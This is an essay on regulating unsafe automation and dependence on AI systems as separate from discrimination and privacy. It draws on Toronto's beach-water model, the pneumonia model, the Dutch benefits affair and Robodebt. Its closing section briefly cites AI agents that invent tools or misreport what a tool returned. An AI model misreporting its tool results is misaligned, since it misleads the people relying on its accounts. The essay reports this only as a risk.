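# Unsafe automation and dependence on AI systems as regulatory problems distinct from discrimination and privacy

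## Automated decisions, and what discrimination and privacy law protect against

Governments, hospitals, banks and employers use automated decision systems, which are software that makes decisions about people or produces the scores or recommendations on which staff base them. The software may follow rules that people wrote by hand, or it may use machine learning to derive rules from past examples. Uses range from welfare eligibility and credit to recruitment and medical diagnosis, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data.

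Discrimination law and data protection law already protect people against some of the harms of automated decisions, and both apply without a special statute on AI. Discrimination law covers the unequal treatment of groups. Data protection law, a branch of privacy law, covers how organisations collect and use information about identifiable people.

### Written rules and learned rules

Canada's immigration department runs systems of both kinds. Travellers from most visa-exempt countries need an electronic travel authorization before they fly to Canada. According to the Government of Canada's *Uses of technology across the department*, software handles some of these applications from start to finish, including the decision to approve them, using rules that immigration officers wrote.

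Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) also applies rules derived from machine learning to visitor visa applications from overseas, a method explained in its *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*. A program searches a large number of past applications for patterns and estimates how likely an officer would be to approve a similar file. Lawyers, policy experts, officers and data analysts review the resulting if-then rules before the department uses them. The software approves the applicant's eligibility in routine cases and sends all other applications to an officer for a full review. It never refuses anyone or recommends a refusal. An officer then runs the security and criminal checks on every applicant and makes the final decision. IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* records that the department began with applications from China and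 India in 2018 and extended the approach to all other countries in January 2022.

In this pair, the system with simple rules decides the whole case, while the more advanced system, which uses learned rules, leaves the final decision to a person. How much of a decision a system takes over is separate from how it reaches its output, and a regulator who looks only at the method will misjudge how much has been automated.

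Governments define automated decisions differently. Canada's federal rules cover software that assists or replaces human judgment, but not plain calculations or criteria already fixed by law, such as a minimum age of 18, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2025), a guide for Australian agencies, uses a wider definition that includes a program that calculates a rate of payment from a formula in legislation. California's statutory definition is narrower than either. It covers only processes "derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence", as quoted in the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), so a set of rules that officials wrote by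 hand could fall outside it. The widest definition is the most useful for questions of safety, because a wrong formula can cut off a person's income just as a wrong prediction can.

### From decision support to full automation

Automation ranges from decision support, where a system recommends and a person formally decides, to full automation, where the system decides alone. Much of what public bodies do lies in between. The Government of Canada treats a decision as partly automated when software settles an intermediate step, gives the officer a score, or merely summarises the file. The Commonwealth Ombudsman also includes fact-finding, for example when a program retrieves records from another agency and a later decision relies on them.

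Under that definition, the person who formally makes the decision may rely on the system a little or a lot. In 2017 the police in Durham, in north-east England, began using a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers still decided whether a suspect went into custody or a rehabilitation programme, but according to the EDPS they frequently followed the rating. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept an automated output despite contrary evidence. The EDPS advises organisations to treat a system as though it were operating alone if staff rely heavily on its recommendations.

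Legal usage can be narrower than this. *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), draft guidance from the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, the ICO, uses "automated decision-making" only for solely automated decisions with significant effects. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated when no person is meaningfully involved in it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, also depends on whether a decision is based solely on automated processing. A lawyer may therefore say a decision was not "automated" when an engineer would say that software did nearly all the work.

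### In the loop and on the loop

A human is "in the loop" when the process cannot produce a decision without that person, and "on the loop" when the system decides by default while the person watches and can step in. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares the first arrangement to a gate and the second to a switch.

Suppose a program proposes to suspend someone's benefit. If it waits for a caseworker to approve the suspension, the caseworker is in the loop. If it suspends the benefit on Friday unless the caseworker objects, the caseworker is on the loop. The two designs might look almost identical on screen, but if the caseworker does nothing, the payment continues under the first and stops under the second. A caseworker who must sign each suspension before it takes effect is still in the loop by this definition, even if they sign routinely.

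The same person can be in the loop for one decision and on the loop for another. Canada's visa officer is in the loop for the visa as a whole, because no applicant receives one without the officer's decision. In routine cases, the same officer is only on the loop for eligibility, because the software has already approved it and the officer may overturn that approval. An outsider therefore learns little from the statement that a process "has a human in the loop" unless it specifies which decision is meant.

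Baum and Laux distinguish people who can intervene before an output takes effect from people who review logs or samples afterwards. The second group can improve later decisions but cannot prevent one that has already taken effect. IRCC does something similar to this later review when it checks whether its tools' results match those of applications that officers reviewed in full. In Baum and Laux's view, a person in the right position to intervene also needs the capacity, information and authority to do so effectively.

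### The parties

Four parties recur in disputes about these systems. The first two are usually called the provider and the deployer, terms from the EU AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, that are defined on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. A provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority, other than for private purposes. When a hospital buys a program that reads X-rays, the software company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. An agency that builds a system for its own use is both.

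The third party is the operator, in this example the radiologist. The EDPS defines an operator as a person with the training to supervise the system and the authority to override its decisions. The AI Act uses the word differently, to cover providers, deployers, importers, distributors and other businesses in the supply chain.

The last party is the person affected, such as a patient, applicant or claimant, who usually has no say in the choice of system and may not know that one exists. Under the Commonwealth Ombudsman's guidance, Australian agencies that buy a system from outside remain responsible for its use and must still manage the same risks. Discrimination claims likewise tend to be brought against the employer, landlord or public body that made the decision. Data protection duties fall mainly on the "controller", the body that decides why and how to process the data, which in practice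 is often the deployer.

### The test in discrimination law

A court hearing a discrimination claim begins with a comparison. Under Directive 2000/43/EC, the EU's law against discrimination on grounds of race or ethnic origin, direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation on those grounds. Indirect discrimination occurs when "an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice" would put people of one origin at a particular disadvantage. An organisation can justify such a practice by showing that it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Other EU directives apply similar tests to sex, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation.

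Automated systems often raise questions of indirect discrimination, because software can disadvantage a group without any reference to it. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a 2019 study of a tool that identified patients at high risk of poor health. The tool gave Black patients lower risk scores than White patients who were equally at risk. The health system had historically spent less on Black patients with the same conditions, and the tool's predictions reproduced that difference.

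The evidence in such cases is comparative. A claimant alleging direct discrimination points to someone without the protected characteristic who fared better in a similar situation, as *Direct discrimination*, a chapter of the *Handbook on European non-discrimination law*, explains. A claimant alleging indirect discrimination often needs statistics. American employment law has a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, which compares each group's selection rate with that of the most successful group. If a screening program shortlists 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.35 divided by 0.50, or 0.70. A ratio below 0.80 suggests an adverse impact that calls for an explanation, but it does not settle the case.

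Claimants rarely have access to a system's inner workings, and the rules of proof make some allowance for this. In EU civil cases, the claimant must establish a presumption of discrimination, which the defendant must then rebut (Mealha, 2026, *Proving Discrimination*). American law has a comparable sequence under Title VII, the federal statute on discrimination at work. The claimant does not have to prove intent, but must identify a practice that causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative, as the law firm Ogletree Deakins explains.

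On June 9, 2026, the US Department of Justice issued an opinion that the federal guidelines on disparate impact, the American term for indirect discrimination, are unconstitutional. The opinion lacks the force of law, and employers can still face liability, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026).

A claimant who wins can typically obtain compensation, or the job or service that was withheld, and a court may order the defendant to end the practice. For an automated system, that could mean dropping a criterion or retraining the model. The remedy succeeds if the group no longer suffers the unjustified disadvantage.

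### The test in data protection law

Data protection law regulates how organisations handle personal data. Article 5 of the GDPR requires them to process the data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and to keep them accurate and secure. It also limits what organisations may use the data for, how much they may collect and how long they may store them. The ICO's *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling* states that the United Kingdom's version of the regulation applies to all automated decisions about individuals and to profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics.

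Lawfulness requires the organisation to have a recognised legal basis, such as consent, a contract or a public task. Security requires protection against loss and unauthorised access. Fairness is the most flexible of these requirements, and regulators invoke it against uses of data that people could not reasonably expect or that harm them without justification. Accuracy applies primarily to the data rather than to decisions based on them. A lender may hold a customer's correct income, address and payment history and still draw a bad conclusion from them. It is less clear whether the conclusion itself counts as inaccurate personal data, particularly when it is a prediction about the future.

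The evidence in a privacy case is mostly documentary, and the organisation has to produce much of it. Under the GDPR's accountability principle, a controller must be able to demonstrate compliance with records of its processing, legal basis and security measures and, for high-risk processing, an impact assessment written in advance. The person affected can demand a copy of their data and information about how it is used, and does not need to draw a comparison with another group.

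The remedies reflect the same concern with information. A person can have wrong data corrected and, in some circumstances, erased, complain to the regulator, and sue for compensation. The regulator can fine the organisation or order it to stop the processing. For solely automated decisions with significant effects, people can also contest the outcome and ask for a human to intervene. That last right comes closest to checking the decision itself, but it helps only someone who knows about the decision and has time to challenge it.

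### A system that passes both tests

The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee points out that some systems are unsafe or ineffective no matter whom they affect. In 2022 Toronto used software to predict when bacteria made the water at its public beaches unsafe for swimming. The developer said the software was 90 percent accurate, but on 64 percent of the days when the water was unsafe, the beaches stayed open because the software was wrong. Forecasting water quality requires no personal data, and a wrong forecast exposes swimmers of every group to the same water.

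Some AI principles and legal definitions already treat safety as a separate concern. Australia's AI Ethics Principles, which the Commonwealth Ombudsman reproduces, list reliability and safety separately from fairness and from privacy. The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident, as given on the European Commission's page, lists death and serious harm to health separately from breaches of fundamental rights. These categories alone do not establish what evidence a regulator should demand or what remedy it should order. They also do not settle what protects people when a system treats every group alike and handles all its data lawfully but is still dangerous.

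## Why unsafe automation is a separate regulatory problem

Automation is unsafe when a system's errors can cause serious harm and nothing outside the system reliably prevents that harm. Safety therefore depends on the setting as well as the software. A hospital may safely use a program that sometimes misreads X-rays if its radiologists reliably catch the mistakes, while a more accurate program may be unsafe in a hospital where nobody checks its readings.

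The case for regulating this separately from discrimination and privacy has four premises:

1. A system can be equally wrong for everyone, handle all its data lawfully and still do grave harm.
2. Finding that harm takes evidence of how accurate the system is and what happens to people when it is in use.
3. Treating everyone equally, or obtaining their consent, does not remove the harm.
4. An organisation can become dependent on a system before the system has wronged any individual.

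Discrimination, privacy violations and unsafe automation often occur together, sometimes in a single system. Unsafe automation is nevertheless a separate regulatory problem, because an organisation can end the discrimination and the privacy violations and still leave people in danger.

### Toronto's beach forecasts

In summer Toronto samples the water at its beaches every day and treats a beach as unsafe when the samples average more than 100 E. coli per 100 millilitres. Laboratory results take up to 24 hours, so for years the city judged each day's water by the previous day's sample. In June 2022 the city replaced this method with a machine learning forecasting model at the two most frequently contaminated beaches. According to the Toronto Star's *Safe for swimming?* (2022), the model used past data and measurements such as rainfall, temperature and wind direction. Its forecasts took precedence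 over the laboratory results, even when those showed high levels of bacteria.

The Information's investigation *Toronto Tapped Artificial Intelligence to Warn Swimmers. The Experiment Failed* (2022) compared the model's forecasts with the daily samples. At Sunnyside Beach, the water was unsafe on 50 days and safe on 44. The model missed 31 of the unsafe days, while the old method would have missed 23. Toronto Public Health, the department in charge, confirmed the analysis for Sunnyside.

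E. coli is more dangerous to children and old people, so the harm was probably uneven even though everyone swam in the same water. The city already treated all ages alike, so equal treatment could not have made the water safer. Consent would not have helped either, because the model used no personal data and swimmers who trusted the beach flag did not know there was a risk to accept. Lifeguards who did know had little choice. Swim Drink Fish, a group that monitors water quality, told the Toronto Star about a lifeguard at Sunnyside who did not want to enter the water but would have had to as part of the job.

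The errors came to light because Isabel Fleisher, a manager at Swim Drink Fish, kept a spreadsheet comparing the forecasts with the results. By August she had counted 30 wrong predictions. The city replied that the model was a significant improvement on the old tests. Five days after the Toronto Star published its story, officials discovered that the model had been using faulty weather data for Sunnyside.

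The developer's figure of 90 percent was an average, which can hide failures like these. Suppose the water at a beach is unsafe on 10 days in 100. A model that predicts safe water every day will be right 90 percent of the time and miss every unsafe day. Swimmers need to know what share of the unsafe days the model catches at their beach, and whether the old method caught more.

A commentary reprinted in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, blames officials for never checking the model's performance over the summer. But Fleisher told The Information that a manager acknowledged in mid-July that the department knew about the problem. By either account, the city already had the samples that showed the errors and kept following the forecasts. The department said its staff made the final decisions, but the posted flags never differed from the model's predictions.

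The daily samples also gave the city a method to fall back on. Toronto ended the pilot and relied on laboratory tests again in 2023 while it worked on a better model for the summer of 2025, according to the City of Toronto's *About Beach Water Quality*. If it had stopped sampling when it bought the model, then from the first day, before any swimmer fell ill, nobody could have measured the model's errors and the city would have had no other method to use.

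An organisation is operationally dependent on a system or supplier when it cannot run a process at an acceptable level without it. Discrimination and privacy complaints are poorly suited to catching this dependence early, because each normally starts from a person who has been treated wrongly or whose data has been mishandled. Toronto avoided dependence by continuing to sample, so its experience illustrates the premise about dependence without proving it.

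### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, a research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* why the most accurate models, neural networks, were never used on patients. On one dataset, the networks scored 0.86 on a measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Logistic regression, a simpler statistical method, scored 0.77.

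The project also tried a less accurate method that produced rules people could read. One of these rules was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to send asthmatics home would have taken away the care that was keeping them alive. The researchers reasoned that the neural networks must have learned the same rule, and possibly other dangerous ones that nobody could see, so they decided the networks were too risky to use.

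This near miss harmed no patients. It shows how an accurate prediction can be dangerous, but not how often that happens.

*Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2023) traces the danger to a confusion between two probabilities. The researchers trained the model to estimate how likely a patient was to survive with the usual hospital care, but they wanted to know how likely the patient was to survive at home. They explicitly assumed that the two probabilities would be similar for low-risk patients, which was false for asthmatics. *The risks of risk assessment* (2024) describes the same problem in general terms. A model built from the records of treated patients estimates risk "under current care", and a patient may appear low-risk because that care was adequate.

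An ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed the mistake, because the predictions matched the records. A regulator therefore needs evidence of both how often a system's predictions come true and what happens to people when staff act on them.

The case is less clear-cut than Toronto's in one respect, because the danger fell on an identifiable group. Some legal systems can treat severe asthma as a disability, and *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) analyses the case as a problem of fairness. Equal scores would not have solved the problem, though. Caruana and colleagues trained a newer, readable kind of model on data from 14,199 of the project's patients, and it learned the same pattern about asthma. One of the two repairs they proposed was to delete the asthma term, which would give an asthmatic the same score as a similar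 patient without asthma. That score would still understate the danger of sending the asthmatic home.

The other repair was to raise the score for asthma by hand, which would help asthmatics but not necessarily anyone else. The new model also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that early or aggressive treatment explained this too. They would have edited those terms as well if further investigation had confirmed this. Lasko and colleagues object that such edits leave the original mistake in place, because the model is still built to answer the wrong question. Patients' consent to the use of their records would not have changed any of this.

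### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

For years the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay their childcare benefits. It used a self-learning algorithm to build risk profiles, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021, according to the law firm Clifford Chance's *Dutch government fraud scandal leads to record-breaking GDPR fine* (2022).

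Discrimination law and privacy law both applied to the case. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated how the tax authority used applicants' nationality and found that the risk model had included it as an indicator from at least March 2016 to October 2018. The regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million for processing that it called "unlawful, discriminatory and therefore improper", as quoted in *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*, a notice from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. It issued a second fine, of €3.7 million, over a blacklist of suspected fraudsters. The tax authority had no legal basis for the list, held some incorrect information on it, and kept the information for too long, according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA issues its highest fine* (2022).

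Suppose the tax authority had never recorded anyone's nationality and had never kept a blacklist. Parents could still have lost their benefits unjustly. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter from the state secretary responsible for compensation, gives five criteria for deciding whether officials were biased against an individual parent:

- They stopped the benefit without assessing the individual case.
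- They demanded too many documents.
- They subjected the parent to a "zero tolerance" investigation.
- They noticed that information was missing and did not ask for it.
- They refused or reduced the benefit over the slightest irregularity.

None of the five mentions nationality or the handling of data. An agency could do all of these things to every parent alike, using records it held lawfully.

The criteria describe the conduct of officials more than the behaviour of software, and they do not explain why the agency selected one parent rather than another. Unsafe automation therefore does not explain the whole affair. The risk model was dangerous because the process that followed a selection could withdraw a parent's benefit over a small irregularity, so a false alarm could ruin a family. If officials had looked at each case individually and asked for missing papers, a false alarm might have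 taken a parent an afternoon to resolve.

By the end of 2025 the government had recognised 43,753 victims. Victims received an average of about €40,400 after a full assessment, and the recovery operation had cost about €6.9 billion, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), the government's answers to questions from the lower house of parliament. The recovery cost was roughly a thousand times the two fines combined. Data protection fines are meant to punish the offender, not to match the victims' losses, but the gap gives an idea of how much of the damage lay outside that procedure.

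The number of victims is disputed. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation. The state secretary called the report incorrect and incomplete, because the postal records it was based on show only that a standard letter went out, not whether or how the parent replied.

### Where official and academic schemes draw the line

The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee divides the risks of automated decision systems into "algorithmic discrimination" and "unsafe or ineffective systems", and sorts the second group into three types.

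The committee uses the label "spurious correlations" for the pneumonia model, which is odd because it also calls the correlation accurate. The label better fits its other example, some hiring tools that score applicants' recorded answers. Researchers raised the scores by adding glasses to a face or books to a shelf, and the journalist Hilke Schellmann scored consistently high while reading aloud an irrelevant Wikipedia entry in German.

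"Unrepresentative datasets" covers tools such as the Ohio Risk Assessment System, which several other states adopted even though its developers trained it on just 452 defendants from Ohio. "Snake oil" covers products that do not work as advertised. The committee's examples are Toronto's forecasts and a sepsis prediction tool used in hundreds of American hospitals.

The committee classifies cases by harm rather than by technical fault, so poorly chosen training data appears in two categories. It lists the Ohio system under unsafe or ineffective systems and a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, under discrimination. The Allegheny tool was trained only on data from low-income families who used public services, and it then targeted such families disproportionately. Correcting the data may solve either problem, but an investigator would need different evidence to establish each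 one.

The White House made a similar distinction in its 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of five non-binding principles that the California committee reproduces. The Blueprint separates "safe and effective systems" from protection against algorithmic discrimination and from data privacy, with different measures for each. For safety, it calls for testing before deployment and monitoring afterwards, and includes the option of withdrawing a system or never deploying it. For discrimination, it calls for tests of disparities between groups, and for privacy, it asks developers to seek people's permission. The fourth principle is notice and explanation. The fifth, human alternatives and fallback, comes closest to the problem of dependence. The principles overlap somewhat, since the safety principle also promises protection from inappropriate or irrelevant use of data. California's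 legislature adopted all five principles in 2023.

The most systematic classification comes from researchers at MIT, who collect lists of AI risks that others have published and sort the entries into seven domains and 24 narrower categories. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* draws on 74 of these lists and more than 1,700 risks. It places discrimination and privacy in two separate domains and the elements of unsafe automation in others. "Lack of capability or robustness", meaning failure to perform reliably under varying conditions, belongs to a domain for system failures. "Overreliance and unsafe use" belongs to a domain for human-computer interaction, and its definition includes harm from inappropriate use in critical situations such as medical emergencies.

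In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) counted how often the source frameworks mention each risk. Their figures come from a version with 65 frameworks, before an update added nine more (MIT AI Risk Repository, *Repository Update*, 2025).

| Category | Share of frameworks that mention it | Share of all listed risks |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% | 6% |
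| Compromise of privacy | 59% | 5% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 56% | 9% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 33% | 3% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 32% | 4% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 1% |

Unreliable performance therefore gets about as much attention as privacy, while over-reliance gets about half as much as discrimination. The counts measure how often authors mention a risk, not how serious it is. They may also overstate the attention to over-reliance in critical processes, because the category includes emotional dependence on AI systems. None of the 24 definitions describes an organisation that can no longer run a process without a given system. The closest ones describe individual users who depend on AI and people who lose control over their own decisions. The repository provides good support for treating unreliable systems as a separate risk, but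 much weaker support for treating operational dependence as one.

### Objections

Discrimination law can often deal with dangerous systems, because unequal error rates can be treated as a form of discrimination. But comparing error rates between groups does not show whether a system is safe. Suppose a diagnostic tool misses 10 percent of serious illnesses in men and 30 percent in women. The developer could close the gap by improving the tool until it misses 10 percent in both groups, or by degrading it until it misses 30 percent in both. A regulator who looked only at the gap could not tell the good remedy from the bad one, and would have had no gap to notice if the tool had missed 30 percent in both groups from the start. A safety test should still report errors for each group, because an average can hide a danger to one of them, as an average over all pneumonia patients would have hidden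 the danger to asthmatics.

Accuracy is already a principle of data protection law, and regulators enforce it, as the fine for the Dutch blacklist shows. But the principle covers only personal data, and Toronto's faulty weather readings were not about any person. In the pneumonia case, the prediction matched the patients' records, and the mistake was in how people planned to use it.

Other parts of the GDPR are broader. Impact assessments have to consider risks to people's rights and freedoms, and the security duties include being able to restore access to personal data after an incident. A determined regulator could use these duties against some unsafe systems that process personal data. But an organisation that has recovered its files may still have no staff who can do the work without the software.

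It is harder to answer the objection that unsafe automation is a safety problem but that product safety and negligence law already cover it. Negligence law lets injured people sue those who failed to take reasonable care, but a Toronto swimmer would have found that difficult in practice. At the city's limit for E. coli, about 32 bathers in 1,000 are at risk of a stomach or bowel illness, according to studies cited by The Information. Someone who fell ill would have had trouble proving that the water was to blame rather than something they ate, and few people sue over an upset stomach.

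Compensation also comes late. By the end of 2025, judges had imposed 17,937 deadlines on the Dutch recovery agency for deciding cases, and the agency had missed 14,083 of them.

Regulators can use product safety law before anyone is hurt, but it focuses on the product, and much of the danger can lie in how an organisation uses it. A public agency that builds its own software may not be selling a product. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 treats software as a product, but it provides compensation only for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a wrongly stopped benefit or a false debt like those Australia's Robodebt scheme raised against welfare recipients.

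This objection refutes the view that every unsafe system needs a new statute. A medical regulator that requires evidence of patient outcomes before approving a diagnostic program already treats safety as a separate question and may need no further powers. The regulatory gap looks widest in public administration, because many of its decisions fall outside product regulation and the harm is often financial.

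Another worry is that separating the risks makes it harder to see how they combine. The Dutch affair supports this worry. Nationality could influence whom officials examined, the blacklist could keep people under suspicion, and the harsh rules put suspected people in debt. An expert on only one of these would have underestimated the overall danger. However, one team can test for all three problems in a single investigation. The worry is more serious where the powers are split between regulators, since each could approve its own part of a process that is dangerous as a whole.

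### The complaint against uniform high-risk rules

Some critics make the opposite complaint, that the law lumps too much together. The EU AI Act classes a system as high-risk if it has a listed sensitive use or is a safety-related part of a regulated product. Providers of all high-risk systems have the same general duties, on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. These duties apply both to a program that ranks job applicants and to one that helps stop a lift safely. The main check needed on the hiring program is a comparison of selection rates, whereas lift safety depends on a known failure rate and a backup brake. These critics say uniform duties lead companies to produce extensive paperwork about risks that hardly matter for their product and too little about the one that does.

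The defence of a single list of general duties is that it allows different tests and makes a provider consider problems it might otherwise ignore. For example, a video hiring tool of the kind described in California's paper, which responds to glasses and bookshelves, may be both useless and unfair. But a provider can also satisfy general wording in a misleading way. If a duty to be accurate does not specify which errors count, a provider could cite an average of 90 percent, as Toronto's supplier did, and never disclose how many dangerous days its model missed. A shared list works better when it requires specific evidence for each kind of harm.

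A list of sensitive uses can also leave out dangerous systems. The AI Act's list includes the supply of water but not the safety of bathing water, so the high-risk duties probably wouldn't apply to a beach forecast like Toronto's.

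## How errors spread through automated processes

Error propagation is the spread of one fault to many cases, to later steps in a process or to other institutions. Toronto's forecasting model covered two beaches, so its mistakes affected only the people who swam there, but other automated errors spread much further. Errors spread through several mechanisms, and a check that stops one can miss the others.

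### Replication

When a program's code misinterprets a rule, it repeats the mistake in every case where the rule applies, whereas an official who misunderstands the rule gets only their own cases wrong. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised debts against welfare recipients from 2015 to 2019, repeated an error in this way nationwide.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, reported in July after taking evidence from 115 witnesses. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the Commission's overview, which explains how the Department of Human Services looked for overpayments before the scheme. The department compared the income that recipients had declared with the income that their employers had reported to the tax office, and each year it chose about 20,000 files with large discrepancies. Before the department raised a debt, a compliance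 officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if the discrepancy remained, asked the employer for details of each payment.

Robodebt removed most of this work. A letter told recipients to go online and explain the discrepancy. If they did not reply, could not explain it or simply confirmed the employer's figure, the software divided that figure evenly among the fortnights under review. The system raised a debt wherever the average exceeded what a recipient could earn without losing benefit, and could add a 10 percent penalty. But the law based benefits on actual income in each fortnight, so that people received help when they earned little.

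Suppose someone spends 13 fortnights on benefit with no earnings, then finds a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. They declare everything correctly.

| Period | Actual income per fortnight | Averaged income per fortnight |
|---|---|---|
| First 13 fortnights, on benefit | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Next 13 fortnights, in work | A$2,000 | A$1,000 |
| Total for the year | A$26,000 | A$26,000 |

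The annual total is right, but averaging has assigned A$13,000 to the benefit period that the person did not earn in that period. The false debt would be smaller, because benefits usually fall by only part of each dollar earned. If, for example, the benefit fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200 a fortnight, the system would claim back A$400 for each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,200 in total. The penalty would raise that to A$5,720. Averaging would cause no error for someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight of the year. The department applied the same rule to everyone, and it produced errors for people with casual or intermittent work.

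The department planned to apply the process to 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, and later added more years. The government expected this measure to provide most of the A$1.7 billion that the wider package would save over five years. In September 2016 the scheme grew from a trial with about 1,000 recipients to 20,000 letters a week, contacting as many people in a week as officers had previously reviewed in a year. Pilots had already shown that only about 40 percent of people contacted the department. Many letters went to old addresses, and when people did not reply, the system averaged their income. By late January 2017 the department had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system.

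The department's own processes for correcting mistakes did not stop the scheme. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet the next year did not mention averaging and falsely stated that payments would be calculated the same way as before. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal later set aside several debts because an average could not prove what a person had earned. The department corrected those people's cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. Appeals correct individual results, but a replicated error continues until someone changes the rule that produces it. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, which made them easier to ignore.

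The responsible minister did not announce until 19 November 2019 that the department would stop raising debts solely from averages. The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, had advised in September that averages alone could not establish a debt, and the Federal Court made a declaration to the same effect when the government settled a recipient's case.

In the class action that followed, the government admitted that it had no proper legal basis for the averaged debts. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2) [2021] FCA 634* (2021) puts the unlawful claims at no less than A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people, of which the government had recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 people. The Commission's totals are slightly lower. The government agreed to cancel the debts, refund the money and pay a further A$112 million,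 including legal costs. A mother told the court that her son had killed himself after the government demanded payment of a debt that she says he did not owe.

In June 2026 the court approved another A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Some payments were due from October 2026, while individually assessed payments will start in mid-2028 at the earliest. AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that about 125,000 people stand to receive money. Before this settlement, the scheme had already cost the government a net A$565 million, according to a Commission figure cited in the Australian Greens' *Robodebt*.

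It is debatable how much the software was to blame. In 2021 the court found little evidence that ministers or senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful, and preferred to see a blunder rather than a conspiracy. The Commission, which had far more documents and witnesses, found "dishonesty and collusion" to conceal the scheme's lack of a legal basis. Averaging made the debts wrong and automation multiplied them, but people kept the scheme running for almost three years after newspapers had reported many examples of false debts.

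The Commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body that could audit them. It also wanted agencies to publish their rules and algorithms for independent experts to examine. The government accepted the Commission's recommendations in full or in principle, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*, and consulted the public on a framework from November 2024 to January 2025. In September 2026 the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced her own bill because no such law existed. Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026) reports that a spokesperson for the Attorney-General replied that consultations were continuing.

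### Chaining

When Robodebt produced a false debt, the department used that figure to deduct money from people's current benefits, take their tax refunds or send debt collectors after them. This is an example of chaining, in which the output of one step becomes the input of the next.

Long chains need very reliable steps. If each of *n* steps works with probability *p*, and all of them must work, the chain succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. A chain of ten steps that are each 99 percent reliable succeeds about 90 percent of the time, while a chain of 100 such steps succeeds 37 percent of the time. For a 100-step chain to succeed 90 percent of the time, each step must be about 99.9 percent reliable.

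The 37 percent figure assumes that the 100 steps fail independently, but often they do not. The same badly scanned form may cause errors at every step, for example. If all the steps fail on the same 1 percent of forms, the chain handles the other 99 percent correctly. If each step fails on a different 1 percent, no form gets through without a mistake. A chain of steps that are each 99 percent reliable can therefore have an overall reliability anywhere from 0 to 99 percent.

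The formula also assumes that no errors are repaired along the way. If checks catch and repair half of the errors at each step, the chance of finishing 100 steps with no unrepaired errors rises from 37 to 61 percent. If they repair nine in ten, it rises to about 90 percent. Some errors also make no difference to the result, while others grow as later steps build on them, so the chance that something goes wrong is a poor guide to how much damage follows.

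These assumptions matter for AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as web browsers and databases. In a multi-agent system, several agents share the work. For example, one may plan, others act and another check. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe agents that invent tools, call real tools with the wrong settings or misreport what a tool returned, with consequences that cascade through the rest of the plan. Language models' abilities are also unexpectedly uneven, according to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025). An agent that has managed several hard steps can fail at an easy one without warning.

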